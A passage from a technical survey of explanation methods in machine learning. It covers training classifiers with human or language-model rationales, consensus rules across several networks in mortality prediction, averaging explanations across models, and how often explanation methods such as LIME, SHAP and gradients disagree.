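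Du and colleagues also trained without rationales, using the sparsity loss. Accuracy on the Kaggle reviews still rose by 1.4 points, more than the self-attention network gained from the full method. Some of the improvement on new data may therefore come simply from penalising the explanation, rather than from the annotators' knowledge. A test with placebo rationales could separate these two effects.

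Training with CREX takes seven to ten times as long as training without it. The paper's table of running times gives 18.1 minutes with CREX and 2.5 minutes without it, although the text mentions 24 minutes with CREX. The finished network runs as fast as any other of its size, since CREX uses the deletions only during training.

### How the credibility score works

To measure how far attributions depart from a rationale, Du and colleagues use a symmetric form of KL divergence that Wang and colleagues had used for their EYE penalty. It divides the absolute scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1, does the same for the rationale, and averages the divergence in both directions:

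symKL(e′, r′) = ½ × ( KL(e′‖r′) + KL(r′‖e′) )

In the four-word example, the scores become 0.43, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.36, and the rationale becomes 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The term for "heist" is 0.14 × ln(0.14 / 0), which is infinite. The divergence is infinite whenever a word outside the rationale has a nonzero score, which is almost always the case.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small constant and reduces the other entries to match. Du and colleagues report finite values, so their calculation must have dealt with the zeros somehow, but they do not say how. The choice of constant makes a large difference, as the same four scores show:

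| Constant in place of each zero | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.78 |
| 0.000001 | 1.28 |

It is still reasonable to compare two networks if the constant is the same for both, but not to compare values from two papers unless both state how they handled the zeros.

Using this score as evidence has a more serious problem. When the constant is very small, the divergence depends mostly on the share of the total score that lies outside the rationale (21% in the example), and the confident loss lowers those same scores during training. The measure also uses omission, the same explanation method as the loss, so it evaluates guided attributions. A lower divergence therefore confirms only that training reduced the quantity it was designed to reduce. Only non-guided attributions, or direct tests of the network's behaviour, can show whether the change extends beyond that quantity.

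Du and colleagues say they developed CREX partly because users are reluctant to trust neural networks, but they did not test it with users. Their results therefore do not show whether people find the new explanations more convincing or would make better decisions with them.

### Asking people for rationales

The film reviews and rationales come from Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They started with 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, and one of the three researchers marked rationales in 1,800 of them, about 8.5 per review.

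Annotators were instructed to highlight the words and phrases that gave the strongest reasons to see the film, or, if the review was negative, not to see it. They were to mark enough to make a convincing case without searching for all the evidence, and they could skim sections such as plot summaries.

To see how much work marking rationales took and how well people agreed, Zaidan and colleagues gave 150 reviews to two of the researchers and two paid students. Each person labelled 50 reviews without marking rationales, marked rationales in another 50 whose labels they were given, and did both for the last 50.

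| Annotator | Rationales per review | Share that at least one other person also marked | Minutes per kilobyte of text: label only | Minutes per kilobyte: label and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 5.0 | 91% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Student 2 | 10.1 | 81% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Researcher 1 | 6.5 | 91% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Researcher 2 | 11.4 | 76% | 0.42 | 1.01 |

For three of the four annotators, marking rationales took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long as labelling alone. The fourth, who was the fastest labeller, took about four and a half times as long. The extra time is usually modest because annotators have to find the evidence anyway to choose a label.

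The agreement figures look high partly because any overlap counts, even a single word. Between individual pairs, agreement was lower. For example, Student 1 marked only 40% of what Researcher 2 marked, mainly because Researcher 2 marked more than twice as much. The researchers also contradicted each other in four cases, where one marked a passage as a reason for a positive label and the other marked part of it as a reason for a negative one. One of these passages mentioned the film's many flaws before saying that it all came together.

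### Learning from what the annotators marked

Zaidan and colleagues did not use a neural network. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for weights *w* that separate the two classes by a wide margin. For each rationale in a review *x*, they made a contrast example *v*, a copy of the review with that rationale deleted. For a positive review, they then added this requirement:

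w · x − w · v ≥ μ

The classifier must score a full positive review at least μ higher than its copy, and a full negative review at least μ lower. Training penalises violations of this requirement but allows them, so one bad annotation does not ruin the model.

Contrast examples resemble CREX's uncertain loss, since both use texts without their rationales. But contrast examples only require the classifier to be *less* confident, while CREX pushes the network towards giving every class equal probability. When Zaidan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on reviews with all the rationales deleted, it did worse than one trained on full reviews but better than one trained on the rationales alone. The remaining text clearly contained useful evidence, as expected when annotators may skip parts of a review. On data like these, the uncertain loss partly penalises the network for correct predictions.

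Zaidan's contrast examples raised accuracy on held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2% with 1,600 training reviews, removing about a third of the errors. CREX gave no such improvement on held-out film reviews. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why their results differ, but Zaidan's result shows that rationales can also help on data from the same source as the training set.

### How many rationales to collect

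The gain from adding rationales levels off quickly. Du and colleagues found that 500 rationales worked about as well as 1,500. Zaidan and colleagues varied both the number of labelled reviews and the number with rationales, so we can compare different ways of spending the same annotation time. The table below assumes that a review with rationales takes twice as long to annotate as one with only a label.

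| Labelled reviews | Reviews with rationales | Cost, in label-only reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

With 800 labelled reviews, adding rationales to half of them gave slightly better accuracy than labelling another 800, and took half the extra time. Adding rationales to the other half barely improved accuracy further. The test set had only 200 reviews, so differences of less than a percentage point do not mean much, but the pattern is the same at both sizes. With training sets of up to 1,200 reviews, adding rationales to just 200 of them produced a statistically significant improvement.

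More labelled examples can still be more useful than rationales. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) used 99,125 human rationales and 128,649 pathology reports to train classifiers that identify where a cancer started. Models trained with additional reports consistently did better than models trained with the rationales, and their explanations were only slightly worse. The researchers also tried keeping only the rationales that were sufficient for the prediction on their own, but the results were inconsistent.

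However, these models were trained on the rationales as extra texts, rather than with a penalty on their explanations. Zaidan and colleagues had already found that their classifier did worse when trained on each rationale as a separate short document than when trained on the full reviews alone. A rationale is useful mainly for what it shows about the text around it, and that information is lost when the rationale becomes a separate document.

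Results from penalties are also mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* describes earlier findings as varied and notes that guiding a model with rationales does not necessarily improve accuracy on text from another domain. It adds that nobody has systematically compared ways of using rationales across a wide range of tasks. Anyone building a classifier should therefore try a few hundred rationales on the actual task before paying for thousands.

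### Wrong marks and missing marks

Annotators can mark irrelevant text or overlook relevant text. Du and colleagues added both kinds of error to their rationales and found that 10% wrong marks did clear harm, while missing marks did little.

The confident loss alone might suggest the opposite, because it does not penalise a wrongly marked word but lowers the score of real evidence that the annotator missed. One possible explanation is that reviewers repeat themselves. If an annotator overlooks "tedious", the review probably contains other criticisms that support the same label, so the network doesn't need that word. But a wrong mark lets the network use a word that may occur throughout the training data.

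Zaidan and colleagues also simulated a lazy annotator by keeping only a random fraction of the rationales in every review. This worked about as well as keeping all the rationales in the same fraction of the reviews. They suspect that real lazy annotators would do better, because people notice the clearest evidence first and that evidence may be the most useful for training. The simulation could not test this because it chose rationales at random.

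Instructions for collecting rationales should therefore ask for a few clear marks and discourage doubtful ones. Checking for wrong marks is likely to be a better use of time than looking for missing ones. This advice is based on reviews, which contain plenty of evidence. In a medical report where one sentence contains the whole diagnosis, missing that sentence could do much more damage.

Another option is to model how annotators behave. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) treats each set of marks as the result of a partly random process. Annotators are more likely to mark a phrase if it matters for the correct answer, but they may also miss things or have their own habits. The classifier can then treat the marks as incomplete evidence of what matters. The paper reports significant gains in accuracy with each annotator's rationales, so the approach did not depend on one unusually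 careful person.

### Whose reasons the network learns

One person marked all the rationales in the 1,800 film reviews, so a network trained on them learns that person's idea of what counts as a reason. This matters less if other people would have marked the same words. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) tested whether different people choose the same rationales.

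The 744 annotators were in six groups, which combined two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and White). They worked on two datasets of sentiment in reviews and one of common-sense questions. They were asked to choose the label themselves and then mark the words that supported it, because people are often wrong about the reasons for other people's choices. Most projects instead tell annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it.

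The six groups chose the same label for 522 of the 1,243 texts. Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on those 522, so the differences they found don't simply reflect different labels. On average, White annotators' rationales were the most similar to those of the other groups. The rationales of young Black annotators were the least similar, especially in the sentiment tasks.

The researchers then compared the human rationales with attributions from 16 language models, none of which they had trained on rationales. In the sentiment tasks, the models mostly agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnic group, except for young White annotators on one of the two datasets. Group differences were small on the common-sense questions. Averaged over the models, the token F1 for agreement was 0.29, and the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.054, almost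 a fifth of that. Larger models predicted better but generally agreed less with the human rationales, and the gap between groups did not shrink with size.

A model could also predict a group's labels well while its rationales match the group's poorly, so comparing accuracy between groups would not have revealed the difference in rationale agreement. Jakobsen and colleagues expect models to be less robust for groups whose rationales differ from the models' own, but they did not test this.

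The evidence is limited because only one person from each group annotated each text, so group differences can be separated from individual ones only by averaging over many texts. The researchers also excluded people whose answers about ethnicity did not match their recruitment profile. Many of them had been recruited as Latino but described themselves as White, which suggests that the groups are less distinct than the design assumes. The models had not been trained on rationales, so the study does not measure what happens when an explanation loss uses one group's marks. This would probably widen the gap, because the loss would penalise the model for relying on words that other groups consider relevant.

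When several annotators mark the same text, their marks have to be combined. In their work on hate speech, Eilertsen and colleagues keep a word if at least half of the people who supplied a rationale marked it. *Disagreeing Rationales* objects that combining annotations this way hides disagreement about both labels and reasons, and that reasonable people can disagree about both when judging hate speech. If two of five annotators always mark a term that the other three do not recognise as a slur, the majority rationale never contains it, and a penalty would train the network to ignore it.

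A softer alternative sets each word's target to the share of annotators who marked it. In the confident loss, the factor (1 − rₜ) would then be 0.6 for this term instead of 1, which would weaken the penalty without removing it. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) keeps the annotators separate. It adds a learned token for each annotator and a short profile of them to the input, and a language model then writes the explanation that annotator might give. In one version, the explanation model receives the classifier's probabilities as text, and no derivatives pass between the two models. Training the explanation model therefore cannot change how the classifier decides, so this version describes the annotators' views without regularising the classifier.

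### Rationales written by language models

Rationales can also be generated automatically. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that such rationales helped a sentiment classifier as much as human ones. Large language models have since made it possible to generate rationales for many more tasks.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) describes a procedure for marking individual words:

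1. Compare the language model's marks with existing human rationales for hate speech, to check that it can do this kind of task.
2. Mark a small set of examples by hand, 30 for sentiment and 30 for grammatical errors, and use them to refine the instructions.
3. Have the language model choose a label, mark the words that justify it and briefly explain its reasoning.

The researchers annotated 2,426 sentences for grammar and about 6,000 for sentiment, where they stopped because of the cost. Apart from the existing hate speech data, people marked only 60 examples. Good agreement with people on hate speech does not guarantee good agreement on grammar, so most of the quality control for the new tasks depends on those 60 examples.

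Other work uses explanations written in ordinary sentences. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) had language models explain why one sentence does or does not follow from another. The models' explanations were competitive in quality with human ones and improved the accuracy of classifiers trained with them. CREX cannot use such explanations directly, because its losses require the evidence words in the input to be marked. Highlights may also be more useful. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Hase and Bansal found in 2022 that highlighted words improved a fine-tuned model on a retrieval task more than written explanations did.

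Better accuracy does not show that a language model's rationales are correct. A language model may have learned the same shortcuts as the classifier. If it treats "sequel" as evidence of a bad review, it will mark the word as a rationale, and the confident loss will not discourage the classifier from relying on it. Human annotators make mistakes too, but a film critic is unlikely to give "sequel" as a reason just because it often appears in bad reviews.

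Having people approve the generated rationales is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models sway people's judgements of how plausible an answer is. An annotator who sees the machine's marks first may therefore accept wrong ones, and wrong marks did clear harm in the CREX experiments. It is safer to have annotators mark a sample of texts before they see the machine's marks, and then compare the two.

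## Requiring several networks to agree

An explanation loss needs someone to specify which evidence is relevant. Consensus methods instead compare several networks. If networks trained separately on the same data give the same answer, that answer is less likely to be an accident of one network's training.

Salman, Payrovnaziri and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Patient Mortality Prediction*, apply this idea to predicting which heart patients will die within a year. They train each network normally, without an explanation loss, and then filter the predictions. The filter only determines which predictions the system withholds, and cannot make any network rely on better evidence.

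### The (n, k) rule

An (n, k) consensus gives an answer only if at least *k* of *n* networks support it with enough confidence:

1. Run all *n* networks on the input and record the probability that each one gives to each class.
2. For each class, take the *k* highest probabilities and keep the lowest of them.
3. Find the class for which this number is largest.
4. If the number is above a threshold p_t, output that class. Otherwise, abstain.

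Suppose five networks give these probabilities for one patient:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Kept by (5,5) | Kept by (5,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Survival | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the (5,5) rule abstains because its larger number is only 0.40. The (5,4) rule leaves out the one dissenting network and predicts death. An ordinary ensemble would average the five probabilities to get 0.75 and also predict death, but it would make a prediction for every patient.

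Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers when it is allowed to abstain. A higher *k* or threshold reduces coverage and usually raises accuracy on the cases the system still answers. Salman and colleagues recommend a *k* close to *n* and a threshold of at least 0.5.

The threshold matters more than this advice suggests. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule as printed makes (5,5) predict death for the patient above, even though the fifth network predicts survival. With a threshold near zero, the printed rule would make (5,5) answer almost every case, but the paper reports that (5,5) answers only about two thirds of cases at thresholds below 0.5. The experiments probably also required the networks to choose the same class, which the printed steps leave out. An implementation can avoid this problem by adding that requirement or keeping the threshold at 0.5 or above.

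Salman and colleagues first demonstrated the rule on five networks trained to read handwritten digits. Shown photographs of dogs and other objects, each network still named a digit, but the answers were almost random, so the (5,5) rule rejected most of the photographs. They also altered images of digits just enough to change one network's answer. The other four mostly still gave the right digit, so (5,4) classified most of the altered images correctly and (5,5) rejected them. This is a mild attack, since a change barely large enough to fool one network is unlikely to fool the rest. An attacker who knew about the rule could target several networks at once.

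### Predicting deaths after a heart attack

The medical test used 5,436 hospital admissions of patients with a current or earlier heart attack. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at one American hospital. The table compares the results at thresholds below 0.5 with those of logistic regression.

| | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 100% | 73% to 77% |
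| (5,5) consensus | about 67% | about 86% |
| (5,4) consensus | about 88% | about 81% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 78% |

These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version reported higher ones, with single networks at 74% to 85%, (5,5) at about 90% on 75% of cases, and (5,4) at about 88% on 89% of cases. Its test set was a tenth of the records, about 544 admissions. Both versions show the same pattern, but the size of the gain depends on the networks.

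Salman and colleagues conclude that consensus significantly outperforms simpler models such as logistic regression. However, they compare the consensus's accuracy on the two thirds of patients on whom five networks agree, who are probably the easier cases, with the simpler models' accuracy on all patients. The consensus is correct for 86% of the 67% of patients it covers, or about 58% of all patients. To match logistic regression, the system would have to classify another 21% of all patients correctly, which means an accuracy of about 63% on the rejected cases. Even the best single network, with an overall accuracy of 77%, would be right on only about 58% of those cases. A fair comparison would let logistic regression abstain too, on the third of patients whose predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5.

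The other reported scores suggest that deaths are more common among the patients the consensus rejects. About 76% of the deaths it predicted were real (its precision), and it predicted about 65% of the real deaths among the cases it answered (its recall). Together with accuracy, these scores determine the death rate in the group they describe. That rate is about 25% for the cases the consensus answered and 31% across all cases, based on the scores for logistic regression, which answered every one. If coverage was 67%, about 42% of the rejected patients died. At that coverage, the consensus correctly identified only about 35% of all deaths, while logistic regression identified 54%. Abstaining is still useful if a doctor then examines the rejected patients, but the system gives no help with this higher-risk group.

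### How many errors the networks share

Salman and colleagues argue that accidental factors, such as the random starting weights, cannot affect many networks in the same way, so adding networks reduces the resulting errors exponentially. Their results can be compared with what independent errors would produce. If five networks were each wrong on 25% of cases, independently of one another, all five would be right on 23.7% of cases (0.75⁵) and all five wrong on 0.1% (0.25⁵). They would agree on about 24% of cases and be right on 99.6% of those.

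| | Coverage if errors were independent | Reported coverage | Accuracy if errors were independent | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 24% | 67% | 99.6% | 86% |
| (5,4) | 65% | 88% | 97.6% | 81% |

The real networks agree much more often than independent networks would, and their shared answers are wrong much more often. All five give the same wrong answer for about 9% of patients, roughly 90 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. All five therefore share more than a third of a typical network's errors.

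The exponential argument holds for errors that are accidents of training, but most of the errors that survive the filter have other causes. Some may come from a shortcut in the records, and others from deaths that nobody could have predicted from the records, such as a fatal accident after a good recovery. Training more networks on the same data does not remove either kind of error.

### Reading feature importance from clusters

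The second half of the method explains the predictions. Before a network converts its outputs to probabilities, it computes one number for death and one for survival, and the larger number decides the answer. The Jacobian is a table whose rows are the input gradients of these two numbers. Salman and colleagues subtract the survival row from the death row. For a small change Δx in the patient's features:

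change in (death output − survival output) ≈ (J_death − J_survival) · Δx

If the death row is (2.0, −0.5) and the survival row is (0.5, 0.5), the difference is (1.5, −1.0). Raising the first feature by 0.1 moves the balance towards death by 0.15, and raising the second by 0.1 moves it towards survival by 0.10.

The gradient for a single patient can be unreliable, so the researchers group similar ones:

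1. Compute the difference vector for every training patient.
2. Start a cluster with the two vectors that have the highest correlation.
3. For each remaining vector, find its lowest correlation with any member of the cluster, and add the vector for which this is highest.
4. Stop when no vector is similar enough, discard clusters that are too small, and start again with the vectors that remain.

They do this separately for each network and then correlate the cluster means across networks. A mean that closely resembles those from other networks is less likely to reflect one network's peculiarities. Features with large positive values in the mean push the prediction towards death, and those with large negative values push it towards survival. For a new patient, the researchers look for the clusters in each network that best match the patient's vector. A good match indicates that the network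 responds to this patient's features as it did to those of a known group. The (n, k) rule for deciding whether to answer does not use this comparison.

In the revised version, the clusters gave sodium a contribution of 46.5 towards death, glucose 19.7, bicarbonate −25.6 and chloride −28.3. The positive value for sodium means that a higher level would raise the predicted risk, not that patients at risk have high sodium. The average sodium level in the data was normal. Some features make sense only together. For example, doctors calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, and a large gap can indicate a serious metabolic disorder. The networks' weights for these three features have the same signs as in that formula, but this is not obvious when the features are listed separately.

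The clusters also suggest that the networks behave somewhat like a linear model. In the first version, Salman and colleagues took one network and correlated the difference vectors of every pair of training patients, almost 12 million pairs. The average correlation was 0.876. In the revised version, lists of the most important features agreed with those from logistic regression 73% of the time on average. A doctor could have got much of the explanation from logistic regression, whose weights show directly how it makes its predictions.

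The evidence that the explanations are credible comes from a cardiologist who co-wrote the paper and found it plausible, for example, that liver and kidney problems raised the predicted risk. The judgement of one person with a stake in the result is weak evidence, particularly without explanations from a worse model for comparison. The paper also infers from the clusters that invasive procedures can reduce the risk of death. But doctors may choose these procedures for patients who are strong enough to undergo them, in which case the procedures would predict survival without causing it.

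The paper offers the rejection of irrelevant and altered images as evidence of fidelity. This tests the predictions but does not measure whether the cluster means are faithful to what the networks use.

### The same answer for different reasons

Networks can agree on an answer and still have different explanations. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed retrained networks with the same data and architecture, varying only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They computed SHAP and integrated gradients for each version.

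To measure consistency, they trained a logistic regression to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. With an accuracy of *M*, where guessing gives 0.5, the consistency of the pair is:

consistency = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

For four digit-reading networks that differed only in their seeds, *M* was between 0.973 and 0.979, so consistency was about 0.05. In the medical task, detecting edema (excess fluid) in 77,483 chest X-rays, retraining changed accuracy by only a percentage point or two, but the average consistency of the networks' explanations was about 33%. The researchers contrast this with 94% for support vector machines, although they trained those only on handwritten digits, a much easier task.

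The measure is deliberately sensitive. If one network's scores are always slightly higher at the edge of the lung, the logistic regression can easily identify that network, even though a doctor would see two nearly identical pictures. Low consistency therefore shows that the explanations differ systematically, but not that the differences matter to a doctor. It does mean that networks agreeing on a diagnosis is no evidence that they agree on the reasons for it.

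### Averaging explanations across networks

A consensus can also combine the explanations themselves. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, collected 81 networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 85 trained to recognise bird species. They explained every network with LIME and with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to an image many times and averages the input gradients. For LIME, the consensus score of image patch *k* over *m* networks is:

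cₖ = (1/m) × Σⱼ Lⱼₖ² / ‖Lⱼ‖

Here Lⱼₖ is the score that patch *k* receives for network *j*, and ‖Lⱼ‖ is the overall size of that network's scores. Normalising by ‖Lⱼ‖ keeps a network with large scores from dominating. Squaring removes the sign, so a patch that counts strongly against the label becomes as important as one that counts strongly for it.

The bird dataset includes outlines of the birds, so the researchers could check whether the explanations highlighted the bird. The consensus matched the outlines better than any single network's explanation did. A random committee of about 15 networks worked nearly as well as all 85. Averaging helps here because the stray patches in the explanations differ between networks and partly cancel out, while most networks use some part of the bird.

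Li and colleagues also measured how similar each network's explanations were to the consensus. Networks closer to the consensus were usually more accurate. With LIME explanations, the correlation was 0.81 on ImageNet and 0.91 on bird images. The relationship did not hold within ResNet, a family of 16 related networks, so it helps little in choosing between similar models. In a small study, about thirty users ranked five networks' explanations in the same order as ranking them by similarity to the consensus.

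All the images showed one main object, and the committee contained only networks known to perform well. In the one example with several objects, the consensus only partly matched their outlines. The researchers regard the consensus as an explanation of the data rather than of any particular model, so a hospital that uses one network cannot present the consensus map as an explanation of that network's decisions. If that network relied on the edge of the picture and the other 84 did not, averaging would hide the problem.

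*Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) averages explanations from three very different models: a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a case the most common label among similar training cases. The explanations must all refer to the same class before they are averaged, so if two models predict "yes" and the third predicts "no", the method reverses the signs of the third model's scores.

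Suppose three models give a feature scores of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4. The average is 0.23, so disagreement reduces the feature's importance without removing it. But scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 average to zero, exactly like a feature that all three models ignore. Anyone using such an average should therefore also report the spread. Each model also has its own explanation method, so some disagreement may come from the methods rather than the models. Vascotto and colleagues tested the idea on five small tabular datasets and describe their results as preliminary. Their main measure is robustness, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation based on a shortcut can also be robust.

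### Making equally accurate models agree

A Rashomon set is a collection of different models with about the same accuracy. If one model in the set refuses someone a loan and another would grant it, the applicant has good reason to challenge the decision. The (n, k) rule would abstain here. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead edit the models' predictions until they agree.

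Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, uses labelled validation data that played no part in training:

1. Find the two models whose predicted probabilities differ most.
2. Collect the validation cases on which one model's prediction is clearly higher than the other's.
3. Find which of the two predicts worse on those cases.
4. Shift that model's predictions towards both the true labels and the average of all the models.
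5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's error on those cases, then apply it to new cases on which the same two models disagree in the same direction.
6. Repeat with other pairs.

For example, suppose the worse model predicts 0.60 on average for a group of cases, the average of all the models is 0.40, and 30% of the labels are positive. The worse model's average is then 0.30 above the labels and 0.20 above the average of all the models. If the method weights these two gaps equally, it lowers the worse model's average prediction for the group by 0.25, to 0.35.

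Haghighat and colleagues tested this on 25 models for each of four tasks, including predictions of income and reoffending. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Reconciliation reduced the disagreement rate by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to averaging the models.

Agreement improved far more than the predictions did. To measure errors the models share locally, the researchers compared each prediction with the outcomes of the 30 most similar validation cases. Reconciliation reduced this error by only 1% to 5%. If all 25 models overestimate the risk for the same kind of person, there is no disagreement for the method to correct. A second method, local patching, compares each model's predictions directly with the outcomes of similar cases. Combining the two methods reduced the local error by 6% to 14%,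 but accuracy fell slightly on all four tasks.

Reconciliation makes consensus weaker evidence. When separately trained networks agree, that is some evidence that the answer is right, but reconciled models agree on almost everything because the procedure made them agree. Applying an (n, k) rule to the edited predictions would give high coverage but no longer pick out the doubtful cases.

### Shortcuts that every network learns

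Agreement can also be misleading when nothing forces the networks to agree. Five networks trained on the X-rays that show the hospitals' metal tokens could all learn to use the tokens, and an (n, k) rule would accept their answers.

*AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier consensus methods, including that of Li and colleagues. The paper deals with detecting disease in chickens from farm recordings, where fans and machinery hum constantly. If the hum differs between healthy and sick flocks, networks of every type can use it. Their explanations may then agree and be faithful, yet identify the hum rather than the sounds of the birds.

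Their check uses the fact that a hum lasts for the whole recording, while a cough is brief. For each of four networks, they mark the moments and frequencies with the highest attributions. They count the points that the networks have in common, then shift each network's marks in time by a different random amount and count again. The ratio of the two counts is an estimated false discovery rate:

FDR = (average count after shifting + 1) / (original count + 1)

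Marks on a constant hum look the same after any shift, so the ratio is close to 1 and the method discounts the networks' agreement. Marks on a cough no longer line up after they are shifted, so the ratio is much smaller. If the cough takes up a tenth of the recording and all four networks mark exactly that part, the ratio is about 0.1³, or 0.001.

To test the check, Madabushi and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding high-frequency noise to every recording of sick birds. The four networks reached accuracies of 94% to 99% on this data. The ratio stayed near 1 for 81 of the 121 noisy recordings and for 19 of the 139 healthy recordings, which had no added noise. The check therefore missed a third of the noisy recordings, even though the researchers had designed the noise to be the kind it detects.

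Other shortcuts would pass the check. If the equipment clicked at the start of every recording of a sick bird, the networks would agree on a brief sound, and the ratio would be low. A real symptom that lasted throughout the recording, such as constant wheezing, would fail it. Patient records and film reviews have no background hum to shift, so the method has no direct equivalent for them. A more general precaution is to train the networks on data from different hospitals or websites, which makes them less likely to learn the same shortcut.

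## Training for agreement between explanation methods

Consensus can also mean agreement between different explanations of one network. If LIME, SHAP and a gradient method all give a feature a high score, the explanation depends less on the choice of method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

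The two main responses to conflicting explanations are to combine them after training and to train the network with a loss that makes the methods agree.

### Six measures of agreement

All but one of the data scientists interviewed thought that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, because each method has its own scale. They judged disagreement by whether two methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One participant described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Many also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

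Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods score the same four features of one case, and we rank each method's scores by size, ignoring sign.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: score | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Method B: score | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Method A: rank | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Method B: rank | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Four of the measures look only at the *k* highest-ranked features of each method, and divide a count by *k*:

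| Measure | Features it counts | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both top-k lists | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | In both lists, at the same rank | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | In both lists, with the same sign | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both lists, with the same rank and sign | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The other two measures use all the features, or any set that the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Four features make six pairs, and the methods disagree about x₁ and x₃ and about x₃ and x₄, so the result is 4/6. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With *d* as the difference between a feature's two ranks and *n* features, it is:

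1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (1 + 0 + 4 + 1) / 60 = 0.4

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what two random rankings would score. On average, random rankings would have a pairwise rank agreement of 0.5 and a rank correlation of 0. Their feature agreement would depend on *k*, the length of the lists being compared. With seven features and *k* = 5, any two lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 and averages 0.71 by chance.

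### Where the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model), input gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. The models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, rated each defendant as likely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants.

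Disagreement was stronger for loan applicants, who were described by 20 features, and stronger still for news texts, where every word is a feature. On the news texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. Part of this trend comes from the measures, because two rankings are less likely to match at a given position by chance when there are more features.

The gradient-based methods fell into two groups on the tabular data. Input gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. This is probably because input times gradient and integrated gradients multiply gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, while the other two methods do not. For example, in a linear model with weights 2 and 1, a case with feature values 1 and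 3 has input gradients of 2 and 1, so the first feature ranks higher. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient and integrated gradients both give scores of 2 and 3, so the second feature ranks higher.

Both rankings are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, and the product measures how much the feature adds compared with a value of zero. Some disagreement therefore remains even when the model is completely transparent.

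Agreement also depends on the unit being scored. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

### How practitioners choose

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for predictions about the COMPAS defendants and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and input times gradient 7.0% of the time. Of the reasons they gave, a third concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

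Choosing explanations by intuition favours credible ones over faithful ones. One participant noted that input times gradient gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on only those two features, people needed to know that, yet they found the explanation showing it the least convincing.

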